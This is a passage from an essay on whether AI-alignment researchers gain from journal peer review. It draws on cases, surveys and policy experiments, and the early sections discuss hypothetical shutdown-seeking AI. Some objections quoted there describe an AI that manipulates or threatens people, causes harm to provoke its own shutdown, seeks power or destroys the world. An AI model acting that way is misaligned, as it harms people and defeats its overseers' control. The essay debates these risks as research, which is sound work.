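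Two forum readers said someone had already proposed the idea. One couldn't remember where, and the other pointed to the draft's own citations. Goldstein and Robinson answered that Nate Soares and colleagues had briefly considered the idea in 2015 and dismissed it, and asked whether there was other work they should read. The second reader replied that they hadn't kept track of the idea because it wasn't useful. A philosopher in the discussion thought this was a poor way to argue, and said a referee who suspects a paper is derivative should find the earlier work or drop the complaint.

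The readers were right that the basic idea was not new. The draft already cited the 2015 paper and a 2016 paper by Jarryd Martin and colleagues, which connects shutdown-seeking behaviour with giving an artificial agent negative rewards. But the readers gave no evidence that anyone had worked out the system of barriers and warnings, or had defended the proposal against Soares's objection that such an AI would manipulate people. Later researchers have cited both the 2016 paper and Goldstein and Robinson's for the idea. The journal was right to treat Goldstein and Robinson's paper as new enough to publish.

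Another forum reader found a much more serious problem. The draft said that if the AI manipulated people into shutting it down, the only result would be a shutdown. The reader pointed out that the AI might do something terrible first, because angering people could be easier than finishing a hard task. It might also carry out a threat instead of just making one, if more harm made shutdown more likely.

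In the published version, Goldstein and Robinson dropped the claim that shutdown would be the only result. They considered that the AI might be either unsafe or useless, such as a system meant to draw cute animals that produces disturbing pictures to get itself turned off. They suggested making shutdown slow after bad behaviour, so that doing the work would be the quicker way to be turned off. If a system did misbehave, its developers could learn from the failure and build a better barrier.

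The new section is a clear improvement, but it answers only part of the objection. Although developers can learn from disturbing pictures, they may not get another try if the AI does enough damage the first time. The authors don't say whether the comment, a referee or their own thinking prompted the change.

They do credit the journal's editor and referees with several smaller points. The editor noticed that an AI told to make exactly a thousand paperclips might count them forever. One referee suggested that people could simply let the AI shut down if it tried to seize power, though a forum reader had already made almost the same suggestion about threats. A referee also imagined an AI that regards all its copies as itself and tries to destroy the world to make sure no copy survives.

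Forum readers knew more about how AI systems work. One objected to the plan to train a system by rewarding it for pressing a shutdown button. The reader argued that a general-purpose model would learn to press the button only in that training environment and would have no reason to look for one anywhere else. Goldstein and Robinson replied in the comments that developers could give some agents the goal in plain English. Months later, the journal article passed peer review with the training proposal almost word for word as it was in the draft and no mention of this objection.

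### Extinction risk in an economics paper

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner wrote a paper on how the risk of human extinction from AI should affect economic decisions. Growiec says editors rejected it seven times without sending it to referees. The editors of *Futures*, a journal about studying the future, said the topic was outside its scope. The rejections included no criticism of the argument.

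An eighth journal sent the paper to two referees, who recommended rejecting it. We have only the remarks that Growiec chose to quote, and one report was apparently just four short sentences. The objections still deserve a closer look, because Growiec dismisses them all and some are stronger than others.

Both referees complained that the authors' probabilities of extinction were subjective and had no empirical support. Growiec replied that nobody can measure how often humanity has gone extinct, and that the argument works even for very small probabilities. This reply is good but incomplete. Suppose extinction would mean a loss of *L* and a safety programme costs *C*. The programme is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than *C*/*L*. Since *L* is enormous, the authors don't need to know whether the total risk is 1% or 20%, but they do need a reason to think that the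 programme would lower it by more than *C*/*L*. A referee could fairly have asked for that reason, since a guess about the total risk doesn't provide one.

One referee also called the definitions of alignment and corrigibility too abstract, and asked for practical ways to achieve alignment and corrigibility. That request is unreasonable, because nobody knows how to align a very powerful AI, and economists can study what would follow from success or failure without solving the problem. The referee also wrote "correctability" for "corrigibility", which suggests they didn't know the field well. Asking for clearer definitions may still have been fair, since readers need to know which outcomes would count as alignment.

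The last objection was that the paper treated an AI takeover as irreversible. Growiec joked that the referee must be counting on action-film heroes, but the referee had a point. Extinction is permanent by definition, but loss of control might not be, so the paper could have allowed for some chance of recovery. If the chance of a takeover is 1% and people would regain control half the time, the chance of a permanent takeover is 0.5%. Halving the probability would rarely change a conclusion that holds for very small probabilities, so the objection was a reason to revise the paper but a weak reason to reject it.

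A researcher who replied to Growiec had published about ten papers on advanced AI in peer-reviewed journals, after many rejections, so it is possible to publish on the subject. Growiec had heard no real objections from friendly audiences at conferences and seminars, whereas the referees, despite their faults, gave the authors at least one point to work on.

### When referees think the target is too weak

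Critics of alignment arguments also have trouble getting published in journals. Thorstad reports that the most common reason leading journals reject papers criticising effective altruism (a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good) is that referees or editors think the criticised views are too poor to deserve an answer. Thorstad's examples include a paper on theorems about whether AI systems would seek power. An editor at the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* rejected it, calling some of the work it criticised "silly napkin-math" and worrying that a published rebuttal would make that work look more scientific than it was.

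The editor may have been right about the theorems. But researchers and funders rely on some of these arguments whatever philosophers think of them, so a good rebuttal would still be useful. The editor's remarks were about other people's work and gave Thorstad no help in improving the paper. If this happens often, a reader can't infer much from the lack of published replies to an alignment argument, because philosophers may have found no mistakes in it or thought the mistakes too obvious to print.

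Referees can also push an author towards a stronger claim. In a draft on the value of preventing human extinction, Thorstad wrote that under many assumptions this value would be "far from astronomical". A referee thought that was too weak, so Thorstad changed it to say that, under many assumptions, work with short-term benefits would be more valuable than work aimed at the distant future. Thorstad says the submitted drafts are often more cautious than the published papers.

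A later dispute shows how journal conventions can hide the most important premise. Some estimates of the value of preventing extinction depend on the "time of perils" hypothesis, that the risk of extinction is high now but will soon fall and stay very low. Thorstad argued in print that the case for it was inconclusive. The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell replied that this was not enough, because even a 1% chance that the hypothesis is true could make preventing extinction extremely valuable.

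Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic. Suppose preventing extinction is worth a million units if the hypothesis is true and one unit if it is false. If the hypothesis has a probability of 1%, the expected value is about 10,000 units. The expected value would fall to two units only if the probability were around one in a million. Thorstad replies in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025) that most detailed claims about the distant future deserve extremely low probabilities, and that anyone who gives this one a probability as high as 1% should argue for it. That may well be true, but it is an additional premise, and Yetter-Chappell objected in the comments that the original paper had not argued for it.

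Thorstad leaves personal probabilities out of academic papers because referees would object that the arguments don't support a precise number. That rule is sensible in general, but here it meant that the published paper didn't say how unlikely the hypothesis had to be for the conclusion to follow. Readers pointed out the gap publicly afterwards.

### How often authors get useful comments

All five cases came to light because someone chose to write about them, so they may not be typical. PJIP's *Results of the APA's Journal Surveys Project (2019-2023)* (2024) covers far more submissions, using 972 reports that authors made to the American Philosophical Association about 19 philosophy journals. Authors received comments on about 60% of submissions when journals are weighted by their number of reports. Across journals, that share ranged from 26% to 99%, and authors' average rating of the comments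 ranged from 2.54 to 3.75 out of 5.

| Journal | Share returned with comments | Rating of comments (out of 5) | Average review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthese* | 99% | 3.72 | 3.5 months |
| *Journal of Philosophy* | 69% | 2.54 | 5.6 months |
| *Ergo* | 66% | 3.72 | 1.5 months |
| *Philosophical Studies* | 63% | 3.18 | 3.7 months |
| *Ethics* | 39% | 3.75 | 3.2 months |
| *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* | 26% | 2.93 | 2.5 months |

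An author who mainly wants criticism should therefore choose the journal carefully. At *Synthese*, almost every author who responded got comments and rated them well, while at *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research* about three in four received only a verdict. The most prestigious journals are not reliably the best for this, and authors gave the *Journal of Philosophy* the lowest rating of the 19.

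These figures have the same self-selection problem as the survey's acceptance rates, and some journals had only about 30 reports. Authors may also mark down comments that led to a rejection. More importantly, the ratings measure what authors thought of the comments, and an author who has made a mistake may not recognise a good objection to it. Yudkowsky and Soares might have rated Schwarz's report poorly, though it was more thorough than most authors can expect.

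There seems to be no good measure of how often two philosophy referees agree about the same paper. If referees usually agree, a hostile report is strong evidence that a rejected paper needs work. If they often disagree, the author may do better to fix the clear mistakes and send it elsewhere. Until someone measures this, authors have to judge each objection on its merits.

### Referee reports written by AI

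Since 2025, authors have also had to wonder whether a person wrote the report. In April 2026, Daily Nous' *Illicit Use of AI by Philosophers Refereeing for Journals* described a graduate student whose paper had received two reports from a well-known philosophy journal. One recommended rejection. The other was more positive, with detailed comments and suggestions for substantial revisions. The student was grateful for both until a reader remarked that the positive report sounded like AI. Detection programs also classified it as AI-written, though the student acknowledged that they are not very reliable. In the comments, the philosopher Daniel Weltman reported being 95% sure of having received an AI-written report too.

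We can't infer from two suspected cases how common this is in philosophy. In computer science, a 2024 study estimated that language models had written between 7% and 17% of the sentences in the reviews it examined. In Times Higher Education's *My paper was probably reviewed by AI*, a journal editor describes asking a language model for a sample review and finding it strikingly similar to one they had received as an author. Both had generic phrasing, unsupported assertions and flawed reasoning.

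AI criticism can be useful, but as the student complained, authors can get it directly from a language model instead of waiting months for a journal to send it. Another philosopher in the discussion tried this in early 2026, giving Claude Opus 4.6 a rough draft of about 5,000 words. The model judged the paper publishable after minor revisions. It missed the draft's main weakness, which was that it ignored a major body of literature, and a doubtful inference that the philosopher discovered only after sending the paper to a colleague. This test involved only one draft and a general request for an evaluation. Newer models may give better results, as may narrower questions, such as whether the premises of one section support its conclusion.

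Publishers have different rules on referees' use of AI. Oxford Academic forbids referees to upload any part of a manuscript to an AI tool, and Elsevier also forbids them to polish a report's wording with one. Taylor & Francis allows AI help with wording. Springer Nature's policy, which Daily Nous quotes, is that "the key question is not whether AI is used, but how it is used". A guest author in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Now Is the Time for AI in Peer Review* (2026) called the situation a grey zone, and wanted referees to disclose their use of AI and remain fully responsible for their judgements. Even strict rules won't help an author much if editors can't tell whether AI wrote a report, so authors should check surprising praise as carefully as surprising criticism.

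### Which errors each kind of reader catches

Philosophers are good at noticing when one word covers two ideas, when a theorem's assumptions don't hold, or when an author has misdescribed a rival view. To do this, they need to know the literature and read the whole paper, which journals ask of referees. Forum readers more often notice that an AI could achieve its stated goal in a disastrous way, or that a training method wouldn't produce the intended behaviour. They are less reliable judges of originality, because they can call an idea old without having to find the source.

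Referees from outside alignment, by contrast, may reject a paper because its subject seems too speculative, without finding the error in its argument. For example, an economics referee who objects to all subjective probabilities won't ask whether safety spending would lower the risk.

Philosophers are likely to be the most helpful referees for an alignment argument that depends on a concept such as preference, rationality or informed desire. If the argument also depends on how developers train AI systems, as many do, people who do that work should review it too, but few of them referee for philosophy journals.

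Authors can also ask philosophers for comments before submitting. Muehlhauser advised sending a good third draft to the philosophers whose work it discusses, and expected many to reply within a month or two. That is faster than most journals, and the author can choose readers who know the subject. But an author can ignore a colleague's email or a forum comment, as Goldstein and Robinson seem to ignore the objection about training in their article. A referee who can block publication is much harder to ignore, so refereeing is most useful for mistakes that an author would rather not fix.

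## Academic standing and who reads the papers

Referees' approval may help the author even when their reviews don't improve the paper. Philosophy departments count publications when they hire and promote people. Other academics get a published argument they can cite and answer. Busy readers can use acceptance as a filter, since it means at least two specialists thought the paper worth printing.

### Jobs in universities and AI companies

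In August 2026, Seth Lazar, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, posted the journal's new policy banning AI-written papers online. According to the policy, as reported in Daily Nous' *After Experiment, Journal Decides to Prohibit AI-Authored Content*, journals have at least two functions: spreading new knowledge and "credentialing" talented researchers. The policy also says that researchers have many other ways to share knowledge but few other ways to get a credential. So for an author who wants a philosophy job, a popular forum post is a poor substitute for an article, even if the post reaches more people.

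It is less clear how many philosophy jobs there are for people who work on AI safety. Justin Weinberg (2026), in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research*, observed that more and more of the profession's institutions are encouraging research on AI. Lazar edits a new annual series on the philosophy of AI, with a conference in Washington. But the announcement, *New: Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* (Weinberg 2026), quotes Lazar as saying that the subject has often been on the margins of the discipline and that many philosophers have had to work on it largely alone. A department that regards the subject as marginal may respect a candidate's article and still hire someone else. There seems to be no count of university posts in AI safety, so nobody can say how much a paper improves a candidate's chance of getting one.

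AI companies are hiring philosophers too. The news page of *Philosophy Now*'s August/September 2026 issue had the headline "Jobs bonanza as AI companies recruit philosophers". The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* mentions six-figure salaries and names Amanda Askell at Anthropic and Iason Gabriel and Henry Shevlin at Google DeepMind.

Journal papers seem to have mattered more in some of these careers than in others. Askell took a PhD at New York University, then worked at OpenAI as a research scientist, and left in 2021 to join the group that founded Anthropic. According to W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, Askell now leads the team that shapes the character of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and is the main author of the "constitution" that describes how Claude should behave. Someone who joins an AI company soon after a doctorate is unlikely to have a long publication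 record, so Askell's training probably mattered more than journal papers.

Lazar's career fits the case for journals better. The Carnegie Endowment's *Seth Lazar* profile describes work on AI in leading philosophy journals such as *Noûs*, and a visiting researcher position at Google DeepMind. But Lazar's *Curriculum Vitae* shows that the Google appointment was for one day a week over six months in 2025, five years after Lazar became a full professor. The papers may well have helped an established academic get access to a laboratory, which is different from a first article getting a junior researcher hired.

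These are also both success stories. To measure the effect of publishing, we would need to know how many well-published philosophers applied to AI companies and were turned down. Without that number, the career argument for journal papers is mostly guesswork for AI companies, though it is strong for university posts.

### Giving other academics something to answer

Publication can draw other academics into a debate because a reply to a paper may itself be publishable, while a forum comment doesn't count as a publication. In 2024, Inchul Yum argued in *Philosophy and Technology* that if developers found an easy way to align AI systems, terrorists and rogue states could use it to align systems with their own destructive aims. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini replied in the same volume with a four-page paper, *Is Alignment Unsafe?*. PhilArchive lists both papers.

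A preprint can get this kind of attention without a journal if its view is provocative and somebody respected criticises it in public, as the debate over "Functional Decision Theory" showed. Most preprints get no such criticism, and academics deciding what to write about have little reason to answer an obscure one.

### Preaching to philosophers

Some researchers worry that only philosophers will read a paper in a philosophy journal. They could mean that these readers would have agreed with the argument anyway, or that they can do nothing about it. The evidence for these two complaints is quite different.

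Philosophers who write about AI safety seem to be an unsympathetic audience. Herman Cappelen, Josh Dever and John Hawthorne, for example, argue in a paper for *Philosophical Studies* that some safety measures may make a catastrophe worse. They assume that AI systems will fail eventually, that a more powerful system does more harm when it fails, and that safety measures let systems become more powerful first. On those assumptions, safety work has negative expected value. Nathaniel Sharadin questions a standard argument that AI systems will seek power because some things, such as resources, would promote almost any goal. He says the argument needs an account of what "promoting" a goal means. Ariela Tubert and Justin Tiehen argue that building safe AI is in tension with building AI with human-level abilities, because those abilities include making choices that transform who we are.

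An argument posted on an alignment forum will probably reach more readers who already think AI is dangerous than the same argument published in a humanities journal. The journal is the better choice if the author wants to test the argument on people who reject its premises.

The other complaint, that philosophers can't act on what they read, is harder to dismiss, because a philosopher who accepts Thornley's theorems doesn't train any models. Publication would still matter if philosophers passed the argument on to people who do, and citations are the obvious way to check whether they have.

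The natural test of who reads these papers is the special issue on AI safety in *Philosophical Studies*, which came out of the CAIS fellowship. According to CAIS, Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks were the guest editors, and submissions were due by 1 November 2023. There seems to be no published count of who cites its papers. A researcher could easily make one by taking five to eight of the papers, looking up the citing works in an index that covers every field, removing duplicates and self-citations, and sorting the rest into philosophy, machine learning and policy.

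A much smaller piece of evidence comes from PhilArchive, which by November 2025 had listed nine works citing one paper on AI risk.

| Where the citing work appeared | Number |
|---|---|
| *Philosophical Studies* | 5 |
| *Philosophy and Technology* | 2 |
| *AI and Ethics* (a paper on governing AI) | 1 |
| Unpublished manuscript on existential risk | 1 |
| Machine learning journals or conferences | 0 |

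The list is very weak evidence that machine learning researchers ignore these philosophers. PhilArchive is a philosophy archive, so it would probably miss most machine learning papers that cited the same work, and one paper can't represent a whole special issue. The list is better evidence that philosophers read and cite one another's work on AI risk.

A much larger survey, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026), helps a little. It mapped 3,550 papers collected up to 9 July 2025. The 1,770 papers on AI ethics all came from two conferences. Of the 1,780 on AI safety, 383 came from an earlier review and the other 1,397 from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the risks and remedies discussed in each group's titles and abstracts. Ethics papers dealt more with injustice and present harms, while safety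 papers dealt more with anticipating risks from more capable systems. Concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both groups.

The map compares topics, so it can't show whether machine learning researchers cite philosophers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that the ethics collection behind the map leaves out journals on the philosophy of AI. Kasirzadeh works partly in a philosophy department, so they probably knew of those journals but considered the two conferences representative of AI ethics without them.

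They also warn that groups that share venues but don't engage with each other may rediscover each other's concepts without citing them. Philosophers who publish in separate journals would be even easier to overlook. An author who wants engineers to use a paper should therefore present it to them directly, since publishing it in *Philosophical Studies* and waiting for them to find it seems a poor plan.

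### Forum readers against journal readers

In 2023, an author on the Effective Altruism Forum urged members to publish their research in academic form, and commenters disagreed about readership. One argued that almost nobody reads the great majority of academic papers, and that a careful forum post probably gets about ten times as many readers as a paper that took the same effort.

Another commenter thought this was too pessimistic. They estimated that a peer-reviewed paper gets about 30 citations on average, and that papers on academic networking sites get ten to a hundred times as many reads as citations, which would mean 300 to 3,000 reads. But the estimate covers all fields, and a few heavily cited papers raise the average, so a typical philosophy paper probably gets fewer reads.

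The best reply was that authors can reach both audiences by publishing the paper and linking to it from the forum. The sceptic accepted that this helps, but warned that posts linking to long PDFs lose about 80% of their readers, and thought that very few forum posts would fit into an existing academic field. Another commenter recommended a simple solution to the first problem, which is to write a readable summary for the forum and link to the paper from there. The second problem is more serious, because an author whose argument fits no field will struggle to find a suitable journal.

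An author who also posts the argument on a forum gains few additional readers for the time the journal version takes. Suppose a forum post takes 20 working days and gets 3,000 readers, and the journal version gets 300. If journal publication takes 38 working days, as guessed earlier, the author could use that time to write almost two more posts, which would get about 5,700 readers. If readership were the only benefit, the average journal reader would have to be worth 19 forum readers to justify the time.

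One academic in the discussion argued that engagement from the world's leading expert is worth orders of magnitude more than engagement from a typical forum reader who doesn't really understand the subject. Another commenter said that an article on health mapping in Uganda, published in a fairly low-ranked journal, had led them to contact its author. Together, the two built a tool for planning health care in remote areas.

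The relevant experts depend on the argument, so an author should identify the premise most likely to be wrong and ask which publications reach the people who could refute it.

Even then, publishing in the journal gains only the expert readers who would not have seen the argument otherwise. Thornley's preprint, for example, had hundreds of downloads before the journal version appeared. An author can also spend a day emailing the ten people whose opinions matter most.

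### Wei Dai's list of problems for philosophers

Wei Dai, who has written about alignment in online forums for many years, posted a list of alignment problems that philosophers might help solve. Six years later, Dai asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why so few philosophers worked on alignment. A few philosophers had told Dai that the list was helpful or that they would think about working on some of the problems, but Dai knew of no concrete results.

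A philosopher replied that about 99% of academic philosophers had never heard of these possibilities and probably wouldn't change fields if they had. Persuading someone to change their life's work usually takes hours of conversation, and it is especially hard for an outsider. Of the perhaps fifty philosophers who engaged with effective altruism or AI safety, some hadn't seen the list and others weren't convinced its problems were the best use of their time. The same philosopher thought AI researchers had little interest in such work and probably wouldn't use it unless the author also worked hard to meet and persuade the right people.

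Dai was alarmed that AI companies together worth trillions of dollars had almost no professional philosophers advising their alignment teams. Dai compared this to building a particle collider with engineers and no physicists.

Another philosopher, who had left other work for AI safety, said that at least a few philosophers were working on alignment at Anthropic. They agreed that the problems mattered but thought they were extremely hard to solve. Academic philosophers already discuss many of them, such as how to choose between decision theories and how to handle infinite quantities in ethics. For each problem, a newcomer would need to read at least ten papers and probably write a book. Derek Parfit spent decades trying to settle the main questions of ethics in *On What Matters*, but persuaded very few philosophers.

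Dai drew the opposite conclusion from the difficulty, that people should slow down AI development until they can solve these problems. The philosopher was more hopeful that future AI assistants would help by setting out all the possible views and the objections to each. Dai doubted that people could read so much argument in time, or that the AI systems would judge well which parts to pursue. Dai later suggested a smaller task for philosophers, to make the problems easier for AI researchers, decision-makers and the public to understand. The philosopher agreed that this would be useful.

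Dai posted the list where most philosophers would never see it. A journal article about a single item would at least have put that item in front of specialists and given them something to answer, but it wouldn't have made the problem easier to solve or made AI companies want the solution. Other outlets may even suit Dai's smaller task better, since a paper written to satisfy philosophy referees is rarely the clearest introduction for an engineer.

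### What acceptance means after an AI-written article

In the summer of 2026, *Philosophy & Public Affairs* published an article that Claude had mostly written. Its listed author was Simon Goldstein, one of the two philosophers who proposed shutdown-seeking AI. The journal is among the most selective in philosophy, so the case raised the question of what readers can still infer from a paper's acceptance.

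According to the introduction to Goldstein's *Philosophy Journal Publishes Largely AI-Authored Article*, Goldstein supplied the article's thesis, developed some of the arguments, corrected some errors, edited some of the prose and approved the drafts, and Claude did the rest. Goldstein compared the process to how a heavy-handed supervisor writes with a PhD student in some fields. *Borde filosofer använda mer AI?* (Svensson, 2026), a Swedish opinion piece, therefore overstates AI's role when it calls the article entirely AI-written.

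As Svensson notes, the journal's editors knew how Goldstein had produced the article, which came with a report on the work with Claude. Claude isn't named as an author because Wiley, the publisher, doesn't allow it. The acknowledgements mention Claude's role, but they come at the end of the article, where many readers won't look. Linacre (2026), in *Philosophically speaking*, quotes Jason Brennan, the editor in chief, as accepting that it was reasonable to ask whether journals should require more prominent disclosure. Linacre also writes that the journal published the article partly to start a debate. If so, the editors may have been more willing to print it than an ordinary paper of the same quality. The case doesn't show that a language model can regularly get past the referees of a leading journal.

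It did start a debate. Goldstein's account had more than 340 comments by late September, and some readers complained that the article was wordy and clumsy. The journal banned AI-authored papers before the end of August.

Goldstein and the journal disagree about what journals are for. Goldstein's stated aim is to discover "new, important truths", and if a language model helps find more of them, a journal has reason to publish the results. But if a journal also exists to identify talented people, a paper written by someone else's software is useless for that purpose, even if its conclusion is true.

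AI help could make a journal publication weaker evidence of a philosopher's ability. Suppose a journal accepts 20% of papers by able philosophers and 4% of papers by weaker ones. An acceptance then multiplies the odds that the author is able by five. If AI help raises the weaker philosophers' rate to 12% and leaves the able philosophers' rate unchanged, an acceptance multiplies those odds by only about 1.7. These percentages are invented, but any help that raises the weaker philosophers' rate proportionally more will have the same effect. Hiring committees may respond by giving more weight to interviews, talks and references.

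Acceptance should hold its value better as a filter for arguments, because referees still have to judge the text, whoever wrote it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks authorship matters here too. In *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (Daily Nous, 2026), he grants that an argument can be sound whatever its source. But he argues that readers have to decide what to read before they know whether it is sound, and that if an expert chose the words, that is some evidence the view deserves attention. It is weaker evidence if the expert merely approved a model's draft. This is convincing for a forum post or preprint, where readers have little else to go on, but it matters less once referees have read the paper carefully.

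AI may make refereeing more valuable to an unknown author. Max Noichl, whose estimate of AI use in philosophy appeared on Daily Nous, found that AI-generated text is increasingly clogging philosophy's preprint servers. An unreviewed paper by a stranger is therefore weaker evidence of serious thought than in 2023. If the paper has been peer-reviewed, it has at least passed a test that most of those preprints never faced.

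Bans and disclosure rules protect the credential only if journals can enforce them. Noichl's detector, MELD, caught 99.7% of AI texts in its developers' own tests, at a setting that wrongly flags 1% of human texts. At that rate, a journal such as *Ethics*, with about 700 submissions a year, would wrongly flag about seven honest authors annually. Noichl mentions that Pangram, a commercial detector, has a reported false alarm rate of one in 10,000, which would mean less than one a decade at such a journal. But detectors still have difficulty distinguishing papers a model wrote from papers it only edited or translated.

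Loi (2025), in *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered Philosophy*, argues that disclosing AI help damages authors' reputations, so relying on honesty rewards those who hide it. A reader's comment on Leiter Reports' *A public choice analysis of the new AI policy* (2026) adds that a pledge is only worth something when the editor knows the person making it. Peer review is supposed to let strangers publish on the merit of their work alone. If editors begin to rely on personal trust instead, alignment researchers without university posts could lose one of the main advantages of submitting to a journal.

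### Philosophers' ties to AI companies

A credential is also worth less if the people awarding it have a stake in the outcome. In the summer of 2026, a guest post on Daily Nous called for stricter conflict-of-interest rules in philosophy and said ties between philosophers and technology companies were especially common. The Week reports accusations that companies hire philosophers to look responsible ("ethics-washing") and fears that the wrong incentives will encourage a rush of low-quality work.

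Anonymous review deals with only part of this. It stops a referee from favouring a paper because the author works at a famous company. But the referee may work for one, or hope to, and neither the author nor the reader will know. If an editor excluded everyone with such ties, they might have trouble finding a referee who understood the paper.

Lazar was a part-time researcher at Google in 2025 and, by August 2026, an associate editor of *Philosophy & Public Affairs*. He lists the Google appointment openly, and there is no sign that it influenced any editorial decision. It could also help philosophical work reach people who build AI systems, which critics say philosophy journals fail to do. Barring editors and referees from any contact with AI companies would make them more independent but probably less well informed. Requiring them to tell the journal about any ties to these companies would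 have much smaller drawbacks.

How much a reader should worry about financial interests depends on the kind of argument. Thornley's theorems would be no less valid if an AI company had paid for them, and any competent reader can check the proofs. But whether real systems are likely to satisfy the theorems' conditions is a matter of judgement, which an author's or referee's financial interest could easily affect. When a paper depends on such judgements, a reader may learn as much from the author's disclosed funding and employment as from the name of the journal.

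## Whether journal publication persuades policymakers

Some researchers submit to journals hoping that officials will give more weight to an argument because it passed peer review. This is a reason to submit only if the review itself influences officials, since a preprint would contain the same argument and list the same university.

Officials might read a journal article directly, or they might rely on evidence reviews, whose compilers may search only academic databases and so miss forum posts. A government might also ask researchers to testify or advise because of their publication record. There seems to be no study of these effects for philosophy papers. The best research on how officials judge evidence concerns economics and social programmes.

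### How officials judge a source

The political scientist Carey Doberstein ran the closest thing to a direct test, and describes it in Public Health Post's *Do Think Tanks Matter?*. Policy analysts in the British Columbia government rated the credibility of excerpts from research on two economic policies. For half of the analysts, Doberstein randomly switched the authors' names and left the text unchanged.

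An excerpt from the Fraser Institute, a right-leaning think tank, got the lowest average rating of the texts on the minimum wage when it carried the institute's name. When analysts thought that University of Toronto academics had written it, the odds of a higher rating nearly quadrupled, which would raise a 50% chance to about 80%. Doberstein also put a left-leaning think tank's name on a paper by Toronto economists, and the odds of a higher rating fell by 68%, which would lower a 50% chance to 24%. Analysts in three other provinces responded in much the same way.

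These effects are large, but they come from the author's affiliation. Doberstein didn't compare a journal article with an unreviewed paper by the same people, so an academic who posts a preprint may already have most of the benefit. Officials probably see a researcher at an AI safety nonprofit as more like a think tank analyst than an academic. A journal's name might help that researcher, but so might a university co-author, and finding one is usually quicker than finding a journal that will accept the paper.

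Officials seem to care much less about research methods. *What policymakers want* (Spohn, Lasky-Fink and Linos, 2026) reports a November 2025 experiment in which 1,713 US local government employees saw pairs of invented programme evaluations and were asked which programme, if either, they would recommend. Fifteen features varied at random.

| Difference between programmes | Increase in chance of recommendation |
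|---|---|
| Large effect instead of no effect | 28 percentage points |
| Favourable politics instead of unfavourable | 8.9 points |
| Low cost instead of high cost | 5.7 points |
| Statistically significant result instead of insignificant | 4.2 points |
| 5,000 participants instead of 20 | 3.2 points |
| Randomised experiment instead of focus group | 2.2 points (not statistically significant) |

Participants also thought that programmes with large effects had better evidence behind them, even when the evaluations were otherwise the same. Only 0.7% of the people invited took part, and few participants were elected officials, so national politicians may behave differently.

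Spohn and colleagues didn't vary where the evaluations were published. If policymakers find a randomised experiment hardly more persuasive than a focus group, peer review by philosophers may not persuade them much either. But "peer-reviewed" is easier to understand than a confidence interval, and Doberstein's analysts did respond to a simple label. The importance of effect size is a bigger problem for alignment authors, because a theorem about shutdown doesn't have one. To persuade officials, an author probably needs to explain what could go wrong, how likely it is and what a government could do about it, and a philosophy referee is unlikely to ask for most of that.

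Another experiment had more encouraging results for researchers. Good Authority's *Do policymakers listen to evidence or their own biases?* reports that policymakers' support for a policy rose by about one point on a seven-point scale when they saw strong evidence. But the strong evidence came from several large studies, while the weak evidence came from single small studies or anecdotes. On cash transfers, for instance, the strong message drew on scholarly reviews and the weak one on a local news story. So the policymakers may have responded to the amount of evidence, its academic source, or both.

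Journal delays could also make an article less persuasive. *Evaluating Use of Evidence in U.S. State Governments* reports that civil servants from three US states preferred programmes with more recent evidence, although Spohn and colleagues found that the year of an evaluation had little effect.

### Whether officials read journals

More officials say they read academic journals than researchers might expect. For *Sir Humphrey and the professors*, Talbot and Talbot (2014) invited all of Britain's senior civil servants to complete a survey, and 340 (8%) did. When asked how they found academic work, 79% mentioned research reports, 61% newspapers and weekly magazines, and 55% academic journals. Only 14% mentioned individuals' blogs. The figure for journals surprised Talbot and Talbot, because many civil servants had told them that departments couldn't afford the subscriptions.

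Senior civil servants didn't use academic research very often. Brecknell (2014), in *Nearly half of senior civil servants failing to use academic research*, reports that 36% used it a few times a month and 36% a few times a year. The article's headline figure of 41% who used it rarely or never only makes sense if it includes those who used it a few times a year.

The results are worse for philosophers. Only 5% of respondents thought the humanities had a lot of impact on policy, compared with 31% for the social sciences and 40% for the sciences. About three quarters found case studies and quantitative research useful, but far fewer said the same of theoretical analysis. Many complained about jargon.

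Some civil servants wanted a way to check the quality of the free material they found online, which peer review could provide. But Talbot and Talbot couldn't tell whether officials valued particular journals the way academics do. Their survey is also twelve years old. Since it was done, more researchers have become interested in working with policymakers, according to the Institute for Government's *Government and academia* (2026). An article therefore has more competition for officials' attention now.

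### What a major government report cites

Officials who never open a journal may still read summaries of journal research. In a 2023 Effective Altruism Forum discussion about academic publishing, one academic described spending several years compiling evidence for government and industry, which involved searching academic databases. The reports left out most unpublished research and, as far as the academic could recall, never included a forum post. This is one person's recollection, but if the people who advise governments on AI work in the same way, a journal article has a big advantage over a forum post.

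The best place to check is the International AI Safety Report, which world leaders requested at a summit in 2023 and the UK government publishes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, review research on what AI systems can do, the risks and how to manage them. The total number of references is 1,451, according to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary. The first 651 include:

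| Type of source | Number |
|---|---|
| Preprints | about 237 |
| AI companies' own documents | about 81 |
| Law journals and law reviews | 5 |
| Journals on applied ethics or AI and society | 4 |
| *Philosophical Studies* | 1 |
| *Ethics and Information Technology* | 1 |
| Forum posts | 0 |

More than a third of these references are preprints, so Bengio and colleagues don't require peer review, but they do seem to avoid forum posts. An author who wants to be cited in a document like this may gain a great deal by turning a forum post into a paper, and much less by then getting the paper into a journal.

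The small number of philosophy papers partly reflects the subject matter. The first 651 references mostly support chapters on AI capabilities, misuse and reliability, and philosophers write little about cyberattacks. The section on loss of control, where alignment arguments fit best, comes later and may cite more philosophy papers. The two papers from *Philosophical Studies* and *Ethics and Information Technology* are about alignment, so experts advising governments sometimes use journal articles on the subject. But these experts also cite a preprint on AI agents by the philosophers Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel.

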